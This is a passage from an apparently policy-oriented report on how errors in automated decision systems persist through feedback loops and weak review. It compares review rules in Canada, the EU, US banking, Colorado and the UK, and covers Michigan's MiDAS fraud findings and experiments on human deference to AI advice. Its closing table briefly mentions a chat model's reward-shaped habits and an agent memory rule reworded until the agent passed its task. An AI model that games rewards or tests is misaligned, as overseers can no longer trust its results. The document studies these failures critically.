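| Colorado's 2024 act | A yearly deadline, or a substantial change | The system | Replaced before it took effect |
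| Colorado's 2026 replacement | A request from the person affected | The decision | Passed in May 2026 |
| UK data protection law | A request from the person affected | The decision | In force since February 2026 |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | A yearly deadline | Each model | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | A schedule the bank chooses | Mainly the models the bank considers important | Current, but not enforceable |

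### Canada's scheduled reviews

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes simple scoring rules as well as machine learning, and systems that produce a score or summary for an official to read before making the final decision. A Canadian version of the Home Office's Streaming Tool would therefore have to comply, even though staff wrote its rules and an official decided every case.

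Before using a system, a department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points takes 15% off its risk score.

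A system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If it also has 60 safeguard points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves down to Level II. With 59 safeguard points, it stays in Level III. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

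The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) required the published assessment of a system to be updated only when the system changed. The version now in force, from June 2025, requires departments to review, approve and update each assessment on a schedule, as well as when the system's functions or scope change. They must also monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, work in fast-changing conditions or belong to the two highest impact levels, but its guidance sets no maximum interval.

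The schedule is valuable because it prompts a review even if an inherited error never triggers one, as may happen. The government's guide on scope treats retraining as a minor change if it has no significant effect on what a model can do or how it works. A model that learns from its own past refusals may behave almost exactly as before, so the retraining would not require a new assessment.

However, they mostly look at a questionnaire that the department answers about its own system. It asks whether the algorithm will learn as it is used, and what the department does to keep its data accurate and unbiased. A department could truthfully give the same answers every year while an old mistake stayed in its records. If officials do not know an answer, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about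 risk, not knowing the answer can lower a system's rating.

The duty to monitor outcomes is more promising because it concerns what the system did to people. The 2023 version also told departments to keep the data that a system used and generated traceable, which could begin a provenance record. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the latest changes, proposed that departments also record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and use them to correct problems. Such records help with errors that somebody has noticed, but if an official agreed with a wrongful refusal, there would be no override to record, as the Home Office's checks on its visa tool showed.

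### Whether Canadian departments comply

There is little public evidence of how well departments follow their schedules. AI Today's *Canada's next AI challenge is execution, not strategy* summarises an analysis in The Hill Times, a Canadian political newspaper, which described 24 June 2026 as a compliance deadline under the directive. Hundreds of automated systems reportedly still needed an impact assessment as the deadline approached. If so, many departments had not completed the assessments they were supposed to be updating. The figure is second-hand, and calculating a compliance rate would require the total number of systems. Some departments may also have caught up since.

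According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the government's first register of its AI systems from several existing sources, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The register also covers AI that the directive does not, so the use of these sources does not prove that departments had failed to publish assessments. But if the government has to consult its answers to Parliament to find out which systems it runs, it will struggle to check whether each one has had its scheduled review.

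The Canadian government also fell behind its own timetable for reviewing its directive on automated decisions. Under the 2021 text, the government was to review the directive every six months after it took effect in April 2019. Eight reviews were due by April 2023, but the government had only just completed the third. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) then extended the interval to two years and allowed extra reviews when needed. Six months was probably too short for a policy that takes many months of consultation to revise. Still, if the department in charge could not keep to its review schedule, other departments may well miss theirs.

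### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, access to essential services, policing and migration, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

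Article 15(4) explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after the provider has put them on the market. The provider must design the system to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will shape its later inputs, or reduce that risk "as far as possible", and must address any remaining loops with suitable measures. The act doesn't specify which measures are enough. For a hiring tool that updates itself from employers' choices, the provider might give less weight to choices that followed the tool's recommendations, or ask employers to interview a few randomly chosen candidates.

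In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper from the University of Vienna, Deman (2026) calls the phrase "as far as possible" ambiguous and points out that the act never defines bias. Statisticians can use the word for any systematic error. The European Commission has described algorithmic bias more narrowly, as repeated errors that create unfair outcomes, such as favouring one group of users over another. If bias has this narrower meaning, Article 15(4) might not apply to a tool that wrongly rejected the same share of every group.

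Three other articles add oversight and monitoring:

- Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override its outputs and stop it.
- Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system in use and inform the provider of risks.
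- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

The EU has thus chosen continuous monitoring over a yearly deadline. The provider must prevent feedback loops, which is difficult because they run through the deployer's records. The provider of a hiring tool cannot tell whether a rejected applicant was suitable unless an employer finds out and tells the provider. Article 72 refers to data that deployers may provide, but deployers may not have any.

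The act may do even less about the best-known example of a feedback loop, which Deman takes from Lum and Isaac's study of PredPol in Oakland. The police uses that the act lists as high-risk involve assessing individuals or evidence, so software that only marks places on a map seems to fall outside the list. Even for the police systems the act does cover, the monitoring duties exempt sensitive operational data, which could include the patrol records needed to detect a loop.

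None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and migration. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Deman's criticism of the act's vague wording supports that argument, since a provider can hardly show that it has reduced a risk enough without a standard for how much is enough. The delay also gives developers at least another year to keep training on the outputs of today's systems before the rule on feedback loops takes effect.

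### Retrained models and lists that staff update

In most of the loops described so far, developers retrained a model between versions or staff revised a list, and the system did not learn by itself. Whether Article 15(4) covers these cases depends on what "continue to learn" means. The table gives the most likely answers, assuming the system's purpose is on the high-risk list.

| Arrangement | Article 15(4), on feedback loops | Article 10, on data quality |
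|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool adjusts itself after every decision | Applies | Applies to the data used before launch, less clearly to later data |
| The provider retrains the tool every quarter on its past decisions | Probably does not apply | Applies to each new training set |
| Staff revise a list of risk scores in the light of past refusals | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
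| The tool never changes, but officials consult its old outputs | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In the second case, the provider trains the model in-house and freezes it before release. The act's recitals, which explain its aims and help courts interpret it, describe continued learning as a system adapting automatically while in use. This suggests quarterly retraining does not count as continued learning. A court could conclude otherwise from the rule's purpose, because quarterly retraining can produce the same loop as daily updates, only more slowly. No court has ruled on the question.

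A provider that avoids Article 15(4) in this way must still comply with Article 10, which requires providers to examine training, validation and testing data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. Article 10 also applies to systems that do not go on learning. Recital 67 of the EU AI Act mentions feedback loops in this context and adds that data sets, "including the labels", should be as complete and free of errors as possible.

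Article 10 is arguably a better rule for inherited errors than Article 15(4), because it covers false labels in the training data. A provider that retrained a tool on its old refusals without checking them could be in breach. Deman points out that Article 10 is mainly designed to prevent bias before a system goes into use, but each retraining creates a new model that has not yet gone into use. The provider would still need a way to find out which refusals were wrong.

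The act is less likely to cover a list that staff update. To count as an AI system, software has to infer how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European version of the Streaming Tool, with yes/no questions and scores chosen by staff, would probably not count as AI, so neither article would apply. Even if it did count, the staff, rather than the tool, would be learning from past refusals. Canada's directive avoids this problem because its test is whether a system helps to make a decision, whatever technology the system uses.

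The last row of the table covers cases like the false diabetes diagnosis in London. Nobody retrained a model in that case, so rules about learning systems would not help. Such a patient has to rely on laws about medical devices or about the accuracy of personal data.

### Bias from several systems at once

Deman believes that the act addresses feedback loops at least to some extent, but she identifies a gap in what she calls emergent bias, which develops when several AI systems interact and can't be explained by examining one of them alone. The act's requirements apply to individual systems, so every system could comply even if together they produced biased results.

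An employer might use one tool to summarise job applications and a second to score the summaries. The first tends to mention career breaks but leave out the reasons, and the second marks down unexplained breaks. The second tool might treat parents fairly when tested on complete applications, and the first makes no decisions to test for fairness. Used together, they disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. If the employer then trains a third tool on the scores, the disadvantage becomes part of its labels.

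Deman is right that no article requires anyone to design against this, but two articles partly address it. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, and the definition of misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interaction, where relevant, when monitoring their systems. These duties may not achieve much. Deman notes that Article 9 does not clearly oblige providers to reduce the risks of misuse after evaluating them, which may be a drafting mistake. The provider of the scoring tool may also have no access to the summarising tool. The employer sees both tools, but most of the duties do not apply to employers.

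### American bank guidance without a yearly review

For 15 years, American bank regulators expected banks to check every model yearly. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance in 2011. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains that banks were to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". They were to check whether the model was working as intended and whether their existing tests of it were sufficient, which could be much less work than testing the whole model again.

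On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew a 1997 document on credit scoring models. The new guidance sets no minimum frequency for checking models. How often a bank checks a model depends on factors such as the model's purpose and methods, how often it changes and what data are available.

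The bank also decides which models are material, based on their purpose and how much business depends on them. For a model it considers immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

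The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a machine learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that summarises their files. Banks are left to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. In the meantime, a false statement in a generated summary could enter a credit file, as one entered the London patient's medical record, and this guidance would not call for any check.

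The guidance keeps some advice that could help limit inherited errors. It tells banks to consider how models depend on one another or share data, which matters when one model's output is another's input. It also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes. But however often a bank does this for a lending model, it has outcomes only for the applicants it approved.

The guidance was also not designed to protect people whom a bank refuses a loan. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and suggests measuring a model's exposure by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects. A wrongful refusal costs the bank the profit on one loan, and the bank never observes that loss. A small lending scheme might therefore count as immaterial even if its model wrongly rejected a large share of applicants.

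### Colorado and the UK rely on requests

Colorado's 2024 act would have applied to AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Organisations using such AI would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. They would also have had to review each system yearly to make sure it was not causing discrimination.

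Because an organisation's own data could create a special risk, the act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the yearly review only if they did not train the system on their own data. A small employer that trained its hiring tool on its own past decisions would therefore have had to carry out the review.

Colorado's legislature postponed the 2024 act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before any organisation had to comply. The replacement gives people rights similar to those in the 2024 act: notice that a system is in use, correction of wrong personal data, and human review on request. It drops the yearly review, the only one of these safeguards that did not depend on the affected person. No yearly review took place under the 2024 act, so its repeal is not evidence that such reviews fail.

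Since February 2026, UK data protection law has allowed organisations to make more kinds of significant decision without human involvement, provided that they give people information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

The UK safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, meaning those without meaningful human involvement. They would not have covered the Streaming Tool as long as officials genuinely decided the cases, and the same goes for the tool that now summarises asylum cases. Yet an official who reads a wrong colour rating or a faulty summary before deciding can carry the error into the decision. Canada's directive does cover such tools.

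### The case against fixed review dates

There is a serious argument for relaxing requirements for regular review. Suppose a bank has 500 models, only 50 of which affect important decisions, and each review takes 40 hours. Reviewing every model once a year would take 20,000 hours. Reviewing the 50 important models every quarter and the other 450 every three years would take an average of 14,000 hours a year, and the bank would find a fault in an important model within about three months instead of a year. A yearly deadline for every model makes this harder because the bank must spend 18,000 hours a year on the less important models, which leaves less time for extra reviews of the important ones.

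The old guidance may also have led to more work than intended. In 2025, the OCC stated that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had read the guidance as requiring this. When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 act, he similarly warned that it would create a complicated compliance system for businesses.

A yearly review also works poorly for a model that changes often. If a developer updates a language model every week, a yearly test covers one version out of 52, and users may have moved on to the next version before the report is finished. Checking each update would find new faults sooner, as the plans that the US Food and Drug Administration approves for medical software are meant to do. The bank regulators cited the speed of change as a reason for excluding generative and agentic AI from their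 guidance.

Critics reply that banks still have to manage these systems somehow. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially about agents. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, and the 2021 count must have been small because few people used generative AI then. The objection is still sound, because rapid change is a reason to check a system more often or differently, and it does not explain why an agent that handles customers' money should have less guidance than an ordinary scoring model.

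Another weakness of flexible schedules is that banks don't have to spend the hours they save on their important models. The bank in the example could review its 50 important models every two years and never review the rest. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes the change as a move to managing models according to their risk. That works only if the bank rates the risk correctly, and a model can look safer than it is if it has inherited an error or been tested only on approved loans.

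Triggers also depend on something appearing to go wrong. The 2011 guidance called validation an important check when economic conditions are good, because estimates of risk can then become too optimistic. Few borrowers default then, so neither complaints nor losses would trigger a review. The 2026 guidance does not repeat this warning. An inherited error can stay hidden in the same way, since the records are consistent with it and the monitoring figures remain steady.

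The case for ending a uniform yearly review is therefore stronger than the case for having no deadline at all. Canada lets departments choose an interval that suits the system, but requires them to have a schedule and to publish the assessment so that outsiders can see how old it is. A maximum interval for each level of impact would make this stricter without treating every system alike. However, these requirements would not help if the reviewer only compared the system with its own records, so dropping a review of that kind loses little protection against inherited errors.

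### Errors that no applicant can see

Review on request takes little work when a system works well, and it directs attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. The Home Office, for example, overturned a far larger share of visa decisions when applicants asked for a review than in its routine checks. Applicants also know facts missing from the file, such as what they actually earn or whether they ever had a certain disease. They can therefore provide evidence from outside the system, which is needed to check for inherited errors.

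But people can contest only what they can see. Take the office that refused 150 of 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. Suppose that 25 of the people wrongly refused had a wrong income on file, and the other 25 live in a district that an earlier tool had misjudged. Ten people from each group ask for a review. The reviewers correct the ten incomes and approve those applications. They uphold the other ten refusals because the addresses are right and the office's records show that people from that district usually get refused.

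Forty of the 50 mistakes remain. Ten of them now look more reliable because a human has confirmed them, and a developer might choose them as good training examples. Only 20 of the 150 refused applicants requested a review, and the office upheld half of those decisions. A manager who did not know that all 20 decisions were wrong might find these numbers reassuring.

An explanation might not have helped the ten people from the misjudged district. Article 86 of the EU AI Act will give people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. Deman notes that the deployer must give this explanation, although the provider knows more about the model's design and assumptions. Even a perfect explanation might show only that the applicant's district counted against them because past applicants from there had been refused. To challenge that, the applicant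 would need other people's files to show that the past refusals were wrong.

Correcting one decision may also leave the error in place for everyone else. If the office approves an application after a review but does not change the training record, the next model will still learn from the original refusal. A right to have one's own case reviewed does not by itself require anyone to check other cases, but requests can do more if an organisation responds to them with a wider check. For example, one successful complaint about a district could lead the office to reopen a random sample of refusals from the same place. Canada's 2024 draft moved towards this approach by asking departments to look for problems in the complaints they recorded.

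Some people never receive a decision they could ask to have reviewed. A recruiter's search may leave out a suitable candidate, who then never hears of the job. An official may see a green rating and wrongly grant a visa, and the successful applicant has no reason to object. A coding mistake may keep a patient off the diabetic screening list, and the patient may not learn of it until their sight is damaged.

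## What human reviewers catch and miss

An organisation can also reopen its decisions without waiting for the people affected to ask. Michigan did this with more than 60,000 findings of unemployment fraud, and its staff reversed most of them. In experiments, people who check an AI's advice as they decide are often much worse at catching its mistakes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims. It often issued the penalty too, with no staff involved. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) describes a woman who collected $6,800 in benefits and then received a demand for $27,000.

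The agency resisted a full review. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) reported that federal officials wanted the cases re-examined and could withhold $100 million in funding. Sander Levin, a Detroit-area member of Congress, had pressed for this. The agency's spokesperson said that state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old, and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. The US Department of Labor replied that the time limit did not apply, because Michigan had been out of compliance with federal law when it made the accusations.

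Staff then spent about seven months reviewing a first batch under the department's oversight and finished in November 2016, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). They reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

People often quote 93% as the error rate of MiDAS as a whole, but the final figures were lower. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

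| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 reversals for people who had never appealed. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from the same period, so reviewing cases only on request would have left most of the errors in place. Levin said many people did not hear of the accusation until after the state had penalised them.

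### What the Michigan reviewers looked at

The reviewers asked whether each person had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had intended fraud. Most of the people they cleared had been overpaid but had no dishonest intent, so MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment and wrongly classified it as fraud.

Another common fault was the agency's rule of taking the wages an employer reported for a three-month quarter and spreading them evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Her $6,500 averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked throughout her claim.

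The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had originally helped to decide. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of them. In 15%, reviewers obtained new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% they used documents that arrived after the original decision.

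By then, the Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging. Reviewers reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the people they cleared may therefore have worked while claiming benefits. The reversal rates measure how many findings the agency could not support. Lack of support is a good reason to cancel a penalty, but the rates don't measure exactly how many people were innocent.

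The table shows that 44% of the findings in cases an investigator had already handled did not hold up on a second review. Human involvement may still have helped the first time, since the computer's own findings failed more often, but the agency may also have sent investigators a different kind of case.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with an AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped but fell far short of solving the problem.

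Other experts have proved harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. That figure understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

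People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. One group followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges in one study followed the recommendations of a risk tool called the PSA 70% of the time, and that several other studies found frequent overrides.

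A high override rate is weak evidence that reviewers catch errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 100, a rate of 10%. One picks cases at random, corrects 10 errors and reverses 90 correct recommendations, which leaves 180 wrong decisions. The other corrects 60 errors and reverses 40 correct recommendations, which leaves 80. Someone has to know the right answers to tell which reviewer did better. *Man and machine* cites a 2025 finding that some judges, though not all, outperformed the algorithm, so overriding can be useful.

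### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments on whether human overseers stop discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it.

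One group of professionals chose without seeing any AI grades. A second group saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had counted.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. They favoured women when they worked without AI, but not when they used the fair AI. When they used the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

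Yet the reviewers did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A weak influence can still add up when it always favours the same group. If an AI preferred the man in 1,000 evenly matched pairs and reviewers chose him 55% of the time, 550 men and 450 women would be hired.

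The payment scheme may have discouraged professionals from resisting the AI recommendations. They earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI. But many real employers set similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override AI recommendations.

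Showing people how an AI reached its grades did not prevent discrimination in this experiment, but it may work better elsewhere. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports better results for parole decisions.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He found that they were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot.

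Green argues that such a policy can do harm. It gives a government a reason to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, since a human will supposedly catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was meant to catch it. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

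Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, gives a current example. US government policy requires extra safeguards when an AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security has avoided this label for several immigration tools, saying it does not rely fully on their outputs. One of these tools scans the border from towers and alerts agents when it detects a person. Froude, who works for an advocacy group and writes in a personal capacity, objects that the alerts determine where agents go. That objection is persuasive, because checking alerts does not show agents whom the tower failed to flag.

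Michigan also adopted such a rule after its scandal, and state law now requires an employee to verify every fraud finding. But a later review reversed 44% of the cases that investigators had handled, which suggests that this rule would not have been enough on its own. The review that caught these errors resembled Green's proposal more than ordinary oversight, because an outside authority questioned the whole practice.

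### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

Two sets of experiments suggest that working with a biased AI can change a reviewer's own judgement, which has so far been the standard for correcting the AI.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether the average expression in a group of 12 faces, shown for half a second, was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

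The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. If a picture gives little clue to its label, the best guess is whichever label is more common. When the researchers trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave every group that label. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

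A new set of participants then worked with the biased classifier for 300 rounds. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their answer. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. More importantly, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the AI to 61.4% in the last block of rounds. The same procedure with other people in place of the AI did not increase the bias, and an accurate AI improved people's judgement.

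Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens once the AI is gone. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in a picture of tissue. The simulated AI gave correct advice except on one type of picture, where it was always wrong. These are the shares of that type that participants misjudged in two of the experiments:

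| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 199 people: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 199 people: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 197 people: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 197 people: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making the same mistake as the AI when they worked without it. They also tended to extend the mistake to pictures with equal amounts of both colours, which the AI had never advised them on. In the experiment with 197 people, about four in five had noticed that the AI made errors.

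These experiments used short tasks with volunteers and ran the second phase straight after the first, so they do not show how long the effect lasts. Real doctors also get some feedback from their patients' outcomes. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

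Regular re-evaluation can wrongly show that an AI is improving if the reviewer has absorbed its bias. Suppose 500 of 1,000 groups of faces are sad and an AI labels 650 as sad, including all 500. An accurate reviewer disagrees with it 150 times. After months of working with the AI, the reviewer labels 610 as sad, accepting 110 of the 150 mistakes. The measured error rate falls from 15% to 4%, although the AI has not changed. If developers then train the next model on the reviewer's labels, its training data will include those 110 mistakes as human-approved labels.

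### Measures that could improve review

A common suggestion is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. This records their unaided opinion, so an organisation can measure how often the AI changed it and whether the change was for the better, as the pathology study did. But Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their first answers still drifted. Vicente and Matute's participants also started without the AI, and their errors still rose from 7% to 37% once the advice appeared. It is safer to give some cases to people who never see the AI's output, since the unaided groups in those experiments made few mistakes.

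Warnings about AI errors help somewhat. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute found that people followed bad advice less, and absorbed less of the bias, when they were told how often the AI was wrong instead of how often it was right. A general warning also worked, but people who received both that warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who had no AI.

An organisation can also plant test cases with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in training, though as a principle rather than a trial result. The radiology experiment shows how much such cases can reveal about a reviewer, but a precise estimate of the reviewer's catch rate requires many of them. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%,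 while catching 120 of 200 would narrow the range to between 53% and 67%. Planted cases also test only for errors that somebody already recognises. If an office believes that people from a certain district are bad risks, nobody will plant a wrongful refusal from that district as an error.

Reviewers also need enough time. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice no more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. If an office makes agreeing with the AI quicker than disagreeing, as the Home Office did with its visa ratings, reviewers are therefore likely to agree more often than they should. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic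 AI* adds that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career, which it may do if managers judge staff by how many cases they close.

Rotating staff is a plausible remedy, because someone new to a system has not yet absorbed its bias, but none of these experiments tested it. Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted within 300 quick judgements, so moving people every year might be far too slow. Returning to unaided work also had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where errors roughly halved in one and hardly fell in the other. It would be better to keep a few reviewers away from the system and have them judge a fixed set of cases each year, so that a change in the other reviewers' standards becomes visible.

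### Why Michigan's reviewers found so many errors

Michigan's reviewers had an easier task than the people in these experiments. They reversed 93% of the findings in the first batch, so someone who reversed every finding without opening the file would have made nearly the same decisions. Vicente and Matute's simulated AI was right in 50 of 60 cases, so participants had to pick out a few errors from mostly good advice. The Michigan figures do not show that the reviewers could have picked out errors under those conditions.

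The reviewers also applied a different rule from the one behind the original findings. The Department of Labor had rejected wage averaging, and nothing in the agency's own records could have reintroduced it. The original investigators worked for the same agency and could also contact claimants, but averaging was still accepted practice when they made their findings, so they could follow the rule carefully and still reach the wrong result where the rule was at fault.

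New evidence also helped the reviewers, who considered late documents and spoke to some claimants, whereas participants in the experiments had only the case and the AI's advice. When evidence of fraud was missing, the reviewers overturned the finding. A reviewer who has to prove the computer wrong will leave many more errors uncorrected than one who has to prove it right. The agency also had a strong reason to review the cases properly, because the federal government was overseeing the work and could withhold money.

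These conditions are hard to meet, and the review still had gaps. It covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so it could not find fraud that the system had missed. It also came too late for many of those it cleared. The state refunded more than $20.8 million, and a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that by then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and that they were still failing credit checks.

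## What a review needs in order to find errors already absorbed

Michigan's reviewers had rules and evidence from outside the computer system. Most reviewers in the other cases had no such standard.

| Case | Reuse of the output, and its speed | Who looked again | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London medical record | A monthly extract passed the diagnosis to the screening service | A nurse, by chance | The patient's own account | False diagnosis found after the invitation |
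| PredPol in Los Angeles | Crimes discovered on patrol could enter the data for the next predictions | The inspector general, after seven years | The police department's own logs | Conflicting logs found, but no test for a feedback loop |
| UK visa tool | Refusals could enter the risk data every quarter | Home Office managers | Often the tool's own ratings | Loop neither confirmed nor ruled out; tool withdrawn |
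| Scotland's hospital admission score | Doctors' responses could alter the data for the next version | The developers | Reasoning about how the system worked | Danger identified but not measured; combined score proposed |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Answers became training examples for a later model within months | OpenAI, after complaints | Word counts, then the reward's scores | Reward and examples removed, too late for GPT-5.5 |
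| IBM's agent memory | A stored rule guided the next task | Researchers | Whether the agent completed the task | Rule reworded; agent passed the task |
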